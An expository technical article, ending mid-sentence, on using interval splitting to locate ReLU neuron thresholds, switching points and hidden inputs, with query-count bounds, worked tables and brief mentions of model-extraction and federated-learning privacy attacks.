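# Recovering neural network inputs and neuron thresholds by interval splitting

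## Neurons, thresholds and activation patterns

Interval splitting finds an unknown number by testing which side of a chosen cut it lies on, keeping that part of the interval, and repeating. Researchers apply it to artificial neural networks, which are functions built from units called neurons. The method suits one of the most common types of neuron, whose output is zero until a weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold and positive beyond it. An observer can use this change to find the threshold by controlling the inputs, or to find the inputs by controlling the threshold.

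### One neuron

A ReLU (rectified linear unit) neuron takes a list of numbers x, multiplies each by a *weight*, adds up the products, and then adds a *bias* b. It outputs the result, w·x + b, if this is positive, and zero otherwise. The neuron is *active* for an input when w·x + b is positive, so its *threshold*, the value that w·x must exceed, is −b. Diakonikolas, Kane and Ma (2026), in *Robust Regression of General ReLUs with Queries*, write the output in terms of the threshold t, as max(W·x − t, 0). Hinz and van de Geer (2020), in *Deep ReLU Programming*, count the neuron as inactive when w·x + b is exactly zero and remark that the opposite choice would work just as well.

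A neuron with two inputs, weights (3, 4) and bias −10 has a threshold of 10. For the input (1, 1), the weighted sum is 7, so the neuron is inactive. For (2, 2), the sum is 14 and the neuron outputs 4. The neuron changes state on the line 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 10, which passes through (2, 1) and (−2, 4). Every point on this line is a *switching point*, also called a critical point in the literature on copying networks. With three inputs, the switching points form a plane. With more, they form a *hyperplane*, a flat set with one dimension fewer than the space around it.

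Changing the bias to −15 gives the line 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 15, through (5, 0) and (1, 3). This line is parallel to the old one but lies 3 units from the origin instead of 2. The weights set the direction of the hyperplane, and the bias only shifts it. Abad, Carlet and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Scalar Probes* that the hyperplane does not completely determine the neuron. Weights (6, 8) with bias −20 give the same line as the original neuron. Weights (−3, −4) with bias 10 also give that line, but the neuron is then active on the opposite side.

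The number w·x is the *projection* of the input, and the neuron's state depends on the input only through this number. The inputs (1, 1) and (−3, 4) both have projection 7, so no bias can make this neuron active for one and inactive for the other.

Some systems store a threshold separately from the bias. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes JumpReLU, a ReLU variant in which each unit learns its own threshold θ. The unit outputs the sum w·x + b when it exceeds θ and zero otherwise. The unit therefore turns on when the projection w·x exceeds θ − b. Its output jumps at that point, whereas an ordinary ReLU neuron's output rises gradually from zero.

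### Several neurons together

The *activation pattern* of a network for a given input is the list of which neurons are active and which are not, usually written with ones and zeros. Hinz and van de Geer give a small example with two inputs and three neurons. Two neurons receive the inputs directly and compute the sums x₁ − x₂ and x₁ + x₂. The third neuron receives their outputs, adds them and subtracts 1, and its own output is the output of the network. A few inputs are enough to produce every pattern that this network has:

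| Input | Sum in neuron 1 | Sum in neuron 2 | Sum in neuron 3 | Pattern | Network output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 0) | −1 | −1 | −1 | 000 | 0 |
| (0, 0.5) | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 010 | 0 |
| (0, −0.5) | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 100 | 0 |
| (0.25, 0) | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.5 | 110 | 0 |
| (0, 2) | −2 | 2 | 1 | 011 | 1 |
| (0, −2) | 2 | −2 | 1 | 101 | 1 |
| (2, 0) | 2 | 2 | 3 | 111 | 3 |

Three neurons could have eight activation patterns, but 001 never occurs because neuron 3 cannot be active when the other two output zero.

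All inputs with the same activation pattern make up a *linear region*. Within each region, the network computes an affine function, which is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. For instance, where the pattern is 111, the example network computes (x₁ − x₂) + (x₁ + x₂) − 1, which simplifies to 2x₁ − 1.

Authors define this term differently. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, found six non-equivalent definitions in use and gave a six-neuron network that has from three to seven regions, depending on the definition. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, call a set of inputs with a common pattern an activation region, and reserve "linear region" for the pieces visible in the function itself. The difference matters to an observer who sees only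 the output. In the three-neuron network, the output is zero for four of the seven patterns, so this observer finds four pieces and cannot locate the borders inside the zero piece.

Hanin and Rolnick also prove that regions with a common pattern are convex, so a straight line crosses each of them in a single interval, which makes a search along a line manageable. A neuron that receives the inputs directly switches at most once along the line, because a line that crosses a hyperplane does so at one point. Neurons in later layers can switch more often. On the line x₁ = 0, neuron 3 of the example is active below x₂ = −1, inactive up to x₂ = 1 and active again above it. The points where neuron 3 switches form its boundary, a bent line with kinks at (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5), where it meets the boundaries of the other two neurons. Rolnick and Körding (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU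 Networks*, prove that in almost all fully connected ReLU networks that meet their assumptions, a neuron's boundary bends where it meets the boundary of a neuron in an earlier layer, and nowhere else.

Far fewer activation patterns often occur than are conceivable. For a single layer of m neurons with n inputs and hyperplanes in general position, Hanin and Rolnick quote the classical count of regions, which is the sum of the binomial coefficients "m choose i" for i from 0 to n. With 100 neurons and two inputs, this gives 5,051 regions, compared with 2¹⁰⁰ conceivable patterns.

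Much of the later work also relies on gradients. The gradient of an output with respect to a set of numbers lists the output's rate of change as each number varies alone. For the neuron with weights (3, 4), the gradient with respect to the inputs is (3, 4) while the neuron is active and (0, 0) while it is inactive.

### Moving the input and moving the threshold

Suppose an observer knows the weights (3, 4), can choose the inputs, and wants to find the threshold. She starts at the origin and moves in the direction of the weight vector, so the weighted sum grows by 5 per unit of distance. If the neuron is inactive at distance 1 and active at distance 3, the threshold lies between 5 and 15, and she can narrow that range by testing distances in between. If she does not know the weights either, each search finds one point on the hyperplane, and she needs several points to work out its orientation.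 Rolnick and Körding search this way along many line segments.

In the reverse problem, the input is hidden, say (2, 3), and the observer sets the threshold. The neuron is active when the threshold is 10 and inactive when it is 20, so the observer learns that the projection, which is actually 18, lies between 10 and 20. *Exponential decay of reconstruction error from binary measurements of sparse signals* (Baraniuk, Foucart and colleagues, 2014) studies this problem for sensors that record only whether a weighted sum of a signal reaches a chosen level. In a neural network, whoever can change a bias can move the threshold. *Cutting Through Privacy* (Diana, Nusser and colleagues, 2025) considers federated learning, in which participants train a shared model on their own data and send only updates to a central server. A malicious server can hold a neuron's weights constant and change its bias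 between exchanges, which moves the hyperplane through a participant's data, and then read private inputs from the gradients it receives.

In both problems, the observer learns the sign of the projection minus the threshold. One of these two numbers is fixed and the other varies, and any interval-splitting procedure works equally well whichever one is fixed.

The two searches differ in how much they recover and what access they require. Once the weights are known, finding the threshold completes the description of the neuron, but finding a projection leaves most of a hidden input undetermined. A projection of 18, for example, fits every point on the line 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 18, so the observer needs a neuron with a different direction to pick out (2, 3). Without prior knowledge of the input, recovering a thousand entries takes a thousand independent directions. Anyone who can use a model can search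 for a threshold by choosing inputs, but searching for a projection means moving a threshold, which takes control over the model's parameters.

### Who searches, and why

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to explain a network's behaviour by its internal workings, want to know what individual neurons respond to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, recall that early manual inspection revealed neurons that track quotation marks, brackets or line length. But single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so knowing a neuron's exact threshold does not establish what it detects. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) proposes collecting the images that strongly activate a neuron, forming a hypothesis about the concept they share, and then testing it. Whole activation patterns can also be informative. Craighero, Angaroni and colleagues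 (2020), in *Investigating the Compositional Structure Of Deep Neural Networks*, grouped images of handwritten digits by activation pattern and predicted label, and found that the misclassified images were mostly in very small groups, often alone. Rolnick and Körding see a use in neuroscience, where experimenters can record some cells of a circuit and must infer the rest.

It is hard for an auditor to measure how much a system leaks when the records are tabular, because a wrongly reconstructed row of numbers may look as plausible as a correct one. To give privacy audits a firmer baseline, *No More Guessing* (2026) presents a reconstruction method that certifies whether its result is correct.

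Attackers may want to copy a model or recover its data. NIST (2025), the American standards agency, lists both model extraction and data reconstruction as privacy attacks, and Vassilev, in a presentation on the agency's website, names query access as one of the capabilities an attacker may have. Abad and colleagues point to the computing power, data and engineering that go into a model, which a thief does not have to supply. For some networks, an attacker who copies the model can also recover some of its training data. Smorodinsky, Vardi and Safran (2024), in *Provable Privacy Attacks on Trained Shallow Neural Networks*, consider two-layer ReLU networks with a single input variable. Under assumptions about how training ended, and if one neuron is active on all the training data, an attacker who knows the weights can compute a finite list of numbers of which at least a constant fraction are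 training points.

### Counting queries

A *query* is a test of one chosen input or threshold, together with its answer. A *round* is a group of queries that the observer sends before any of their answers arrive. The *precision*, ε, is the length of the final interval containing the unknown value. A method is *adaptive* if it chooses each query using earlier answers, and *non-adaptive* if it fixes all queries in advance.

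Suppose a threshold lies between 0 and 16 and the observer wants to know it to a precision of 1. Testing all 15 whole numbers in between takes 15 queries in 1 round. Halving the interval each time takes 4 queries in 4 rounds. Sending three queries at a time to cut the interval into quarters takes 6 queries in 2 rounds. The number of queries matters when the observer pays for each use of a model, and the number of rounds matters when a server has to wait for participants. Diana and colleagues use all the neurons of a layer in parallel to speed up their search.

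In higher dimensions, the case for adaptive queries is stronger. The 100 lines that cut a plane into at most 5,051 regions can be read as 100 non-adaptive queries about a hidden point, so their answers distinguish at most 5,051 possibilities, whereas 100 adaptive answers could distinguish up to 2¹⁰⁰. Baraniuk and colleagues note that as the region that may contain the signal shrinks, a hyperplane chosen in advance becomes less likely to cut it. If all thresholds stay at zero, doubling the number of measurements at best roughly halves the error. When they instead update the thresholds in batches to follow the current estimate, the error falls exponentially.

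A query count is *tight* if no method can beat it by more than a constant factor or a stated smaller term. Proving this requires a lower bound that holds for every possible method, which Baraniuk and colleagues obtain by counting bits. Any method that recovers a signal with s non-zero entries to within an error γ needs at least s·log₂(1/γ) yes-or-no answers, so the error cannot shrink faster than exponentially with the number of answers.

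Such bounds can also show that queries are needed for more than splitting. An interval needs an active end and an inactive end before it can be split, and the active end takes many queries to find if the neuron is rarely active. Diakonikolas and colleagues study how to fit a ReLU neuron with d inputs from unreliable outputs. Their method uses about d + min(1/p, 1/ε) queries, up to logarithmic factors, where p is the share of normally distributed random inputs that activate the neuron and ε is the error of the fitted function. They also prove that no method can use substantially fewer than 1/p + d queries if its error is to be small compared with p. For a neuron with a weight vector of length 1 and a threshold of 3, p is about 0.00135, so random trial takes about 740 queries on average to find the first active input.

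## Finding one threshold by halving an interval

### The procedure

An observer who knows one input at which a neuron is inactive and another at which it is active can close in on the switching point between them by repeated halving. Computer scientists know the method as binary search, and numerical analysts as bisection. It works as follows:

1. Start with an interval of length L at whose ends the neuron is in different states.
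2. Test the midpoint.
3. Keep the half whose ends still differ. If that half is longer than ε, go back to step 2.

Take the neuron ReLU(2x − 0.6) on the interval [0, 1]. At x = 0 the sum is −0.6 and the neuron is inactive, while at x = 1 the sum is 1.4 and it is active. Four tests give the following results, of which the observer sees only the states and not the sums:

| Test at x | 2x − 0.6 | State | Remaining interval | Length |
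|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | active | [0, 0.5] | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | −0.1 | inactive | [0.25, 0.5] | 0.25 |
| 0.375 | 0.15 | active | [0.25, 0.375] | 0.125 |
| 0.3125 | 0.025 | active | [0.25, 0.3125] | 0.0625 |

The actual switching point is x = 0.3, so the neuron's threshold is 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. An observer who knows that the weight is 2 can double the ends of the last interval to place the threshold between 0.5 and 0.625.

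With several inputs, the interval becomes a straight segment between an inactive point and an active one. Choo, Goldberg and Teh (2026), in *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*, repeatedly halve such a segment in a problem unrelated to neurons. Each stakeholder accepts a random mixture of options if its expected value reaches a private minimum and rejects it otherwise, so the response again depends on whether a weighted sum reaches a threshold. Their proof of correctness relies on one end of the interval always being rejected and the other accepted, which keeps the switching point in the interval. A ReLU neuron is inactive at its switching point, so that point can coincide with the inactive end of the interval but never with the active end.

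Each query halves the interval, so its length after k queries is L/2ᵏ. This is at most ε when 2ᵏ is at least L/ε, so the search needs ⌈log₂(L/ε)⌉ queries, where the brackets mean rounding up. In the example, L/ε is 16, which gives 4 queries. A ratio of 1,000 takes 10 queries and a ratio of a million takes 20, so each further decimal digit of precision requires about 3.3 more queries. An observer who does not yet know the states at the two ends needs two more queries to check them.

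### The matching lower bound

Suppose an adversary answers the queries without fixing the switching point in advance. Each test inside the current interval cuts it into two parts, and the adversary gives the answer that leaves the longer one. For instance, if the observer first tests 0.3 on [0, 1], the adversary replies "inactive", which leaves [0.3, 1]. Any point inside the remaining interval fits all the answers so far, so the adversary can later declare it to be the switching point. A test outside the interval adds no information, because earlier answers already imply its result.

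Each query splits the interval in two, and the threshold may lie in the longer part. That part is at least half the interval, so in the worst case at least L/2ᵏ remains after k queries. No method can therefore guarantee a precision of ε with fewer than log₂(L/ε) queries. Rounded up to a whole number, this bound is exactly the number of queries that halving needs, so halving is optimal.

A counting argument gives the same number. Nowak (2009), in *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search*, notes that it takes at least log₂ N yes-or-no answers to single out one of N hypotheses. If L/ε is 1,000, the interval contains 1,000 cells of length ε, and nine answers can form only 512 patterns, too few to distinguish them. When all the cells are equally likely, the best possible average is 9.976 queries. Nowak also explains that the bound can be reached on a line because the points are ordered, so some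 test always splits the remaining candidates evenly. With half-spaces in several dimensions, there may be no such test.

### When the count holds

The count assumes that the neuron switches exactly once in the interval, that every answer is correct and that each answer carries one bit.

If the ends of the interval agree, the observer has no reason to prefer either half. *Computing approximate roots of monotone functions* (2023) cites a proof that finding an approximate zero of a function that is neither monotone nor known to change sign can take, even in one dimension, a number of evaluations proportional to 1/ε, where ε is the permitted error in the function's value. The proof assumes a limit on how steep the function may be. If a neuron in a later layer is inactive only in a short gap in a long interval, the observer may have to test many points before hitting the gap. If the neuron switches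 three times, the ends differ and halving finds one switching point, but the answers don't reveal the other two.

If one answer is wrong, the observer discards the half that contains the switching point, and later correct answers only lead her towards the point where she got the wrong answer. Real-valued answers can reduce the number of tests below the logarithmic number that halving needs, if the observer also knows something about the function's shape. For example, if she knows that the slope of the example neuron is 2, a single output of 0.4 at x = 0.5 gives the switching point as 0.5 − 0.4/2 = 0.3. Without such knowledge, numerical values may be no more useful than signs. Sikorski and Trojan recall that bisection is optimal for infinitely differentiable functions with opposite signs at the ends, even though the searcher sees the function's values.

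### Fewer rounds, more queries

Halving is fully adaptive, whereas a fixed grid sets every test point in advance. For L/ε = 1,000, the observer tests all 999 borders between cells in one round. Fewer tests would not be enough, because 998 tests leave at most 999 parts, and the longest of these must exceed ε.

Between the two lie designs with N evenly spaced tests per round. These cut the interval into N + 1 equal parts, and the answers show which part contains the switching point. The interval shrinks by a factor of N + 1 each time, so the search takes ⌈log(L/ε)/log(N + 1)⌉ rounds, the logarithm to base N + 1. For L/ε = 1,000:

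| Tests per round | Rounds | Queries in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 5 | 15 |
| 5 | 4 | 20 |
| 9 | 3 | 27 |
| 31 | 2 | 62 |
| 999 | 1 | 999 |

Testing in parallel uses more queries than testing one point at a time because the answers overlap. The neuron is inactive at every test on one side of the switching point and active at every test on the other, so nine tests can produce only ten patterns of answers, compared with 512 for nine unrelated yes-or-no answers. A round of nine queries therefore yields at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits.

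The best design depends on how much waiting for a round matters relative to making a query. If each round counts as ten extra queries, the total is equivalent to 110 queries for halving, 1,009 for the grid, and only 57 for nine tests per round. The number of tests can also vary between rounds. Three rounds of five tests and one of four distinguish 6 × 6 × 6 × 5 = 1,080 parts, using one query fewer than the four-round design in the table.

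The adversary argument extends to this case. If the adversary leaves the longest part after every round, the numbers of parts in the rounds must multiply to at least L/ε, so k rounds take at least k((L/ε)^(1/k) − 1) queries. For three rounds and L/ε = 1000, this bound is 27. *Searching, Sorting, and Cake Cutting in Rounds* (Brânzei, Paparas and Recker, 2020) proves the corresponding result for finding an item in a sorted list of length n. Its method needs at most k·n^(1/k) queries in k rounds, and the paper shows that even randomised methods cannot improve on this by more than a constant factor. Each query has three possible answers (less, equal or greater), which affects only the constant.

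Adaptive queries are also less private. Xu, Xu and Yang (2020), in *Optimal query complexity for private sequential learning against eavesdropping*, consider an eavesdropper who sees the queries but not the answers. Halving lets the eavesdropper locate the unknown value to within ε, because the last query is always that close to it. The grid's queries are the same wherever the value lies, so they reveal nothing about it.

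Intermediate designs mix the real search with queries that disguise it. Xu and colleagues quote an earlier result for an unknown value that is fixed but arbitrary. On an interval of length 1, the searcher needs about log₂(1/ε) + 2K queries to limit the eavesdropper's chance of locating the value to within an interval of length 1/K to at most 1/K. With ε = 0.001 and K = 10, this is about 30 queries, far closer to the number for halving than for the grid. More queries are needed if the value is random and uniformly distributed. The count then grows like K·log₂(1/ε) as the searcher seeks finer precision under the same privacy requirements.

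### Using prior knowledge

Halving treats all parts of the interval alike, but an observer who thinks some locations are more likely can lower the average number of queries by testing those first. To measure the possible saving, we can divide the interval into n cells of length ε and let pᵢ be the probability that the switching point is in cell i. The *entropy* of these probabilities is H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. H equals log₂ n when all cells are equally likely and falls towards zero as the probability concentrates in one cell.

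Entropy bounds the average number of queries because a search strategy is a kind of code. Suppose each query asks whether the switching point lies in cell j or an earlier one, and the observer writes 0 for yes and 1 for no. Each cell then gets a string with one digit for each query needed to reach it. No string is the beginning of another, and the strings have the same alphabetical order as the cells. Bruno, De Prisco and Vaccaro (2025), in *Old and New Results on Alphabetic Codes*, explain that every code with these two properties also yields a search strategy. Known bounds on code length therefore apply to searches. Every strategy needs at least H queries on average, and the best strategy needs fewer than H + 2.

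For eight cells with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16, 1/32, 1/64, 1/128 and 1/128, halving always takes three queries. Testing the borders from left to right takes 1.98 on average, which equals the entropy H, but seven in the worst case. This order follows the general rule of placing each test so that the probabilities on its two sides are as equal as possible. If all cells are equally likely, the rule reduces to halving. It does not always give the best strategy, but its average stays below H + 2. Bruno and colleagues describe algorithms that find the optimum in O(n log n) time. For one uneven distribution over eleven cells, they give an optimal average of 3.22 queries, against an entropy of 3.18.

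The gap of up to two queries cannot be closed in general. Bruno and colleagues show this with three cells whose probabilities are 0.01, 0.98 and 0.01. The entropy is only 0.16, but the lowest possible average is 1.99 queries, because the observer must test both borders of the middle cell to confirm that it is the right one.

Wrong probabilities can add many queries. In the eight-cell example, an observer who tests from left to right usually needs seven queries if the switching point is usually in the last cell. *Binary Search with Distributional Predictions* (Dinitz, Lavastida and colleagues, 2024) points out that with n cells, relying on wrong probabilities can lead to a number of queries proportional to n. Alternating between tests chosen by probability and tests at the midpoint is a simple safeguard. No test can widen the interval, so the midpoint tests keep the total to at most about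 twice that of halving.

Dinitz and colleagues obtain a finer guarantee with a method that alternates between splitting the predicted probability and searching near the ends of the remaining interval, with each phase longer than the last. The average number of queries is at most a constant times (H + log η), plus a constant, where H is the entropy of the true distribution and η is the average distance, in cells, that probability has to move to turn the predicted distribution into the true one. *Tree Search With Distributional Predictions* (Dinitz and Dong, 2026) extends the method from lines to trees and shows that both terms are necessary. The H term remains when the prediction is perfect, and the log η term remains when the true location is certain but the prediction puts it elsewhere.

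If the observer has a single guess at the threshold, she can start there and double her distance from it until the neuron changes state, then repeatedly halve the interval between the last two points. Suppose the threshold is 0.3, she wants to find it to within one millionth, and she guesses 0.30001, which is ten millionths too high. She finds the neuron active at the guess and at 1, 2, 4 and 8 millionths below it, and inactive at 16 millionths below. Three halvings narrow the remaining eight millionths to one, for a total of 9 queries, whereas halving the whole of [0, 1] would take 20. Starting from a guess of 0.8 would take 39. Doubling is also the natural way to start when the observer knows no upper end for the interval.

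### Recovering an exact fraction

Halving keeps shrinking the interval that contains the switching point but, in general, never determines the point exactly. Choo and colleagues prove a version of this limit by counting. A finite search produces a finite string of yes-or-no answers. There are only countably many such strings but uncountably many real numbers in an interval, so finding the number exactly requires some additional knowledge about it.

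Halving can recover the switching point exactly if it is known to be a fraction whose denominator is at most Q. Two different fractions p/q and p′/q′ of this kind differ by |pq′ − p′q|/(qq′). The numerator is a nonzero whole number, so it is at least 1, and the denominator is at most Q². The fractions are therefore at least 1/Q² apart, and an interval shorter than that contains at most one such fraction. Once halving has produced such an interval, the observer can work out the fraction without further queries.

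In the example, suppose the observer knows that the denominator is at most 10, so she needs an interval shorter than 0.01. Three more tests, at 0.28125, 0.296875 and 0.3046875, reduce the earlier interval to [0.296875, 0.3046875], which is about 0.0078 long. For each denominator from 1 to 10, she then checks whether the smallest fraction at or above the left end is also at or below the right end. Only 3/10 passes, so she has found the exact switching point with seven queries in total. If she knows the weight is 2, she also has the exact threshold, 0.6.

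Such bounds arise when a network's parameters are whole multiples of a common step. A neuron with one input switches at −b/w, and the step cancels in this ratio. If the weight is at most 127 steps in size, the denominator is at most 127, and 14 queries suffice on an interval of length 1. Trying every denominator is slow when Q is large. *Packing Linear Programs and Fractional Knapsack using Comparison Oracles* (2026) describes how to find the fraction in time polynomial in the number of digits of Q by using continued fractions, which write a number as a chain of nested divisions.

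Halving to a length of 1/Q² takes about 2·log₂ Q queries. Weyers and Vinodchandran (2025), in *Fast Rational Search via Stern-Brocot Tree*, note that this is optimal up to an additive constant, because the number of candidate fractions grows in proportion to Q². For Q = 10, there are 32 candidates from 0 up to but not including 1, so halving the ordered list of candidates instead of the interval would take five queries instead of seven. For Q = 1,000, the list has 304,192 entries, and halving it would take 19 queries instead of 20.

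Weyers and Vinodchandran also offer a method for when no bound on the denominator is known. It tests simpler fractions first, forming each one by adding the numerators and adding the denominators of the two fractions that currently enclose the target. Starting from 0/1 and 1/1, the search for 3/10 passes through 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 2/7. To avoid long runs of steps in one direction, it doubles its stride and then works back by halving. It needs at most 2.585·log₂ n queries for a fraction with denominator n. In trials on 1,000 random fractions with denominators up to 1,000, it took 15.1 queries on average and 23 at most, compared with 20.7 and 21 for halving followed by continued fractions.

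This method stops when a test hits the target exactly, so the answers must distinguish "equal" from "less" and "greater". A ReLU neuron's state does not make this distinction, because the neuron is inactive both at its switching point and just below it. An observer who sees only that state could test 3/10 and still not rule out a slightly larger fraction with a huge denominator, so she needs the bound on the denominator to know when to stop.

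## Finding many switching points on one line

A straight line through a network's input space usually crosses the hyperplanes of many neurons, so it contains many switching points. An observer can find them with fewer tests by splitting the line for all the neurons together, because searching for each point separately would repeat many tests. We assume for now that she sees the complete activation pattern at every input she tests.

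### Splitting all intervals together

The procedure extends halving as follows:

1. Start with an interval of length L and record the patterns at its two ends.
2. Test the midpoint of every remaining interval that is longer than ε.
3. Discard each half whose ends have the same pattern, keep the other halves, and go back to step 2 until no interval is longer than ε.

Step 3 is safe because the points that share a pattern form a convex region, so no neuron switches between any two of them. Diana and colleagues split intervals the same way to separate the private inputs of a batch.

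Take the neurons ReLU(x − 0.2), ReLU(x − 0.45) and ReLU(x − 0.9) on [0, 1], with ε = 1/16. The pattern is 000 at the left end and 111 at the right end.

| Length before splitting | Tests and patterns | Halves kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5: 110 | [0, 0.5], [0.5, 1] |
| 0.5 | 0.25: 100; 0.75: 110 | [0, 0.25], [0.25, 0.5], [0.75, 1] |
| 0.25 | 0.125: 000; 0.375: 100; 0.875: 110 | [0.125, 0.25], [0.375, 0.5], [0.875, 1] |
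| 0.125 | 0.1875: 000; 0.4375: 100; 0.9375: 111 | [0.1875, 0.25], [0.4375, 0.5], [0.875, 0.9375] |

The search takes 9 tests, compared with 12 for three separate searches and 15 for a grid. The patterns also show which neuron switches in each final interval. For example, the pattern changes from 000 to 100 across [0.1875, 0.25], so the first neuron switches there. The observer can send all the tests in one row of the table at once, so she needs four rounds, the same number as for a single switching point.

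The tests can be counted in general by arranging the intervals in a tree. Level 0 is the whole interval, and level j consists of up to 2ʲ intervals of length L/2ʲ. If there are n switching points, at most n of the intervals on any level contain one, so the observer makes at most min(2ʲ, n) tests on level j. This bound still holds when a switching point falls exactly on a cut, because the neuron is inactive there and the pattern changes across only one of the two neighbouring intervals.

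Suppose n and L/ε are powers of two, with n no larger than L/ε. The first log₂ n levels take 1 + 2 + 4 + … + n/2 = n − 1 tests. Each of the other log₂(L/(nε)) levels takes at most n. The total is at most

n·log₂(L/(nε)) + n − 1.

For n = 4 and L/ε = 1,024, this is 4 × 8 + 3 = 35 tests, whereas a grid takes 1,023. Four separate searches would take 40, so sharing the early tests saves only 5, and most of the advantage over the grid comes from halving. For other values of n, the formula exceeds the sum of the levels by less than 0.09n. If L/ε is not a power of two, the observer has to round it up to the next one.

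The formula gives the worst case, in which the points separate into different intervals early and every branch of the tree must continue to the bottom. If all four points lie in the same final interval, the observer makes one test per level and finishes after 10 tests.

### A nearly matching lower bound

To see how much a cleverer method could save, we can consider an easier problem. Suppose the line is divided into n equal blocks, each containing one switching point, and the observer knows which neuron switches in which block. When she tests a point, she already knows the state of every neuron except the one that switches in that point's block. She therefore learns only whether that neuron's switching point lies to the left or right of the test point.

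The observer now has n separate problems, each on an interval of length L/n. By the bound for a single threshold, an adversary can force her to use at least log₂(L/(nε)) queries in every block. Queries in one block never help in another, so she needs at least n·log₂(L/(nε)) queries in total. Without the hint, she needs at least as many in the worst case.

The splitting method exceeds this bound by at most n − 1 tests, less than one per switching point. These are the tests that cut the line into n blocks, which the hint makes unnecessary. If every block is at least 2ε long, the method's total is less than twice the lower bound. The excess matters less at finer precision:

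| Switching points | Splitting, L/ε = 1,024 | Lower bound | Splitting, L/ε = 1,048,576 | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| 4 | 35 | 32 | 75 | 72 |
| 16 | 111 | 96 | 271 | 256 |
| 64 | 319 | 256 | 959 | 896 |
| 256 | 767 | 512 | 3,327 | 3,072 |

Interval splitting loses its advantage over a grid as the number of switching points, n, grows. At n = 512 and L/ε = 1,024, both methods take 1,023 tests in the worst case.

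The lower bound applies to an observer who sees only activation patterns, but one who sees output values can extrapolate from them. *Navigating the Deep* (2025) describes a search that measures the slope of the output at both ends of a segment, then predicts where the two straight pieces would meet, and the output there, if the segment had only one switching point. If the actual output at that point matches the prediction, the search accepts the point; otherwise, it splits the segment. A segment with one switching point therefore takes a fixed number of queries, whatever the precision.

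### The minimum gap

Two switching points more than ε apart always end up in different intervals. Closer points may share an interval, depending on where the cuts fall. With intervals of length 1/32 on [0, 1], a cut at 0.46875 separates the points 0.45 and 0.47. The points 0.26 and 0.28 are equally close, but both lie in [0.25, 0.28125]. An observer who sees complete patterns notices that two neurons switch in this interval and can continue splitting it. If she learns only that something changed, she may mistake the pair for a single point.

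The minimum gap can be much smaller than the typical distance between neighbours. Suppose n points fall independently and uniformly on a line of length L. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and a given pair lies within a small distance g with probability about 2g/L, so the expected number of pairs this close is about n²g/L. This number reaches 1 when g is L/n². The exact average minimum gap is L/(n² − 1). For 100 points, this is about a ten-thousandth of the line, while neighbours are on average about a hundredth of the line apart.

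Putting ε = L/n² into the formula gives n·log₂ n + n − 1 tests. For 100 points, rounding up gives 14 whole levels and at most 827 tests, compared with 9,999 for a grid of spacing ε. However, this precision often fails to separate all the points, because the chance that some pair lies closer than ε is about 63%. All gaps exceed ε with probability at least 1 − n(n − 1)ε/L. Raising this bound to 99% for 100 points requires 20 levels and at most 1,427 tests.

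An observer who sees complete patterns can separate the points with fewer tests, because she can stop splitting an interval once only one neuron switches in it. Most points have no very close neighbour, so isolating all n points takes about n/ln 2, or 1.44n, tests on average, which is about 144 tests for 100 points. She then needs further tests only to locate the isolated points more precisely.

The switching points of a real network need not be spread uniformly along a line. In *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) analyse two-layer ReLU networks without biases, searching along a line with a random starting point and direction. An observer who receives the gradient of the output at each tested point finds the leftmost change in the gradient by repeatedly halving the interval. She then searches again from just beyond that change, until she has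 done one search for each of the h hidden neurons.

Milli and colleagues show that two given switching points lie within ε of each other with probability at most 3^(4/3)·(ε/c)^(2/3), where c measures how far the two weight vectors are from parallel. A given switching point lies more than l from the starting point with probability at most 2/(πl). Searching a range of order h/δ at a precision of order c(δ/h²)^(3/2) is therefore enough to keep the total risk of failure below δ. The query count depends only logarithmically on range and precision, so the search takes on the order of h·log(h/δ) queries for fixed c. Uniformly distributed switching points would allow a coarser precision, but that would reduce the query count only by a constant factor.

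### When changes cancel

The gradient is a sum over the active neurons, so different sets of active neurons can give the same gradient. Milli and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the neurons' weight vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a linear combination of the others. But a network with more hidden neurons than inputs cannot meet this condition.

Chen, Klivans and Meka (2021), in *Efficiently Learning Any One Hidden Layer ReLU Network From Queries*, give a counterexample with one input and three neurons. For a bump between 0.6 and 0.7, it is

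f(x) = ReLU(x − 0.6) + ReLU(x − 0.7) − ReLU(2x − 1.3).

| Input | Pattern | Output | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 0.6 | 000 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 to 0.65 | 100 | x − 0.6 | 1 |
| 0.65 to 0.7 | 101 | 0.7 − x | −1 |
| above 0.7 | 111 | 0 | 0 |

The slope changes by 1, −2 and 1, which add up to zero. An observer who sees only outputs and slopes finds that both are zero at x = 0, 0.5 and 1, so she discards both halves and misses all three switching points. With the complete patterns, she would have found them, because the pattern is 000 at 0.5 and 111 at 1.

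If she continues testing despite the equal answers, choosing each test based on earlier answers does not help, because every answer is zero until a test hits the bump. After k tests, at least one untested gap has length L/(k + 1) or more, and a bump no wider than that gap can fit inside it. To be certain of finding a bump a thousandth of the line wide, she needs at least 1,000 tests. Chen and colleagues therefore conclude that when the bump's width is a power of the permitted error ε, the number of queries must grow as a power of 1/ε instead of as log(1/ε).

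Even a narrow bump can matter. Chen and colleagues point out that a bump of width r, multiplied by r^(−3/2), keeps roughly the same root-mean-square size as r shrinks, while the number of queries needed to find it grows like 1/r. The weights needed to produce such a bump grow as it narrows, so limiting the weights keeps narrow bumps low.

Any fixed finite set of tests leaves room for a bump. Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues (2026), in *Finite Probes Suffice*, prove this with the function

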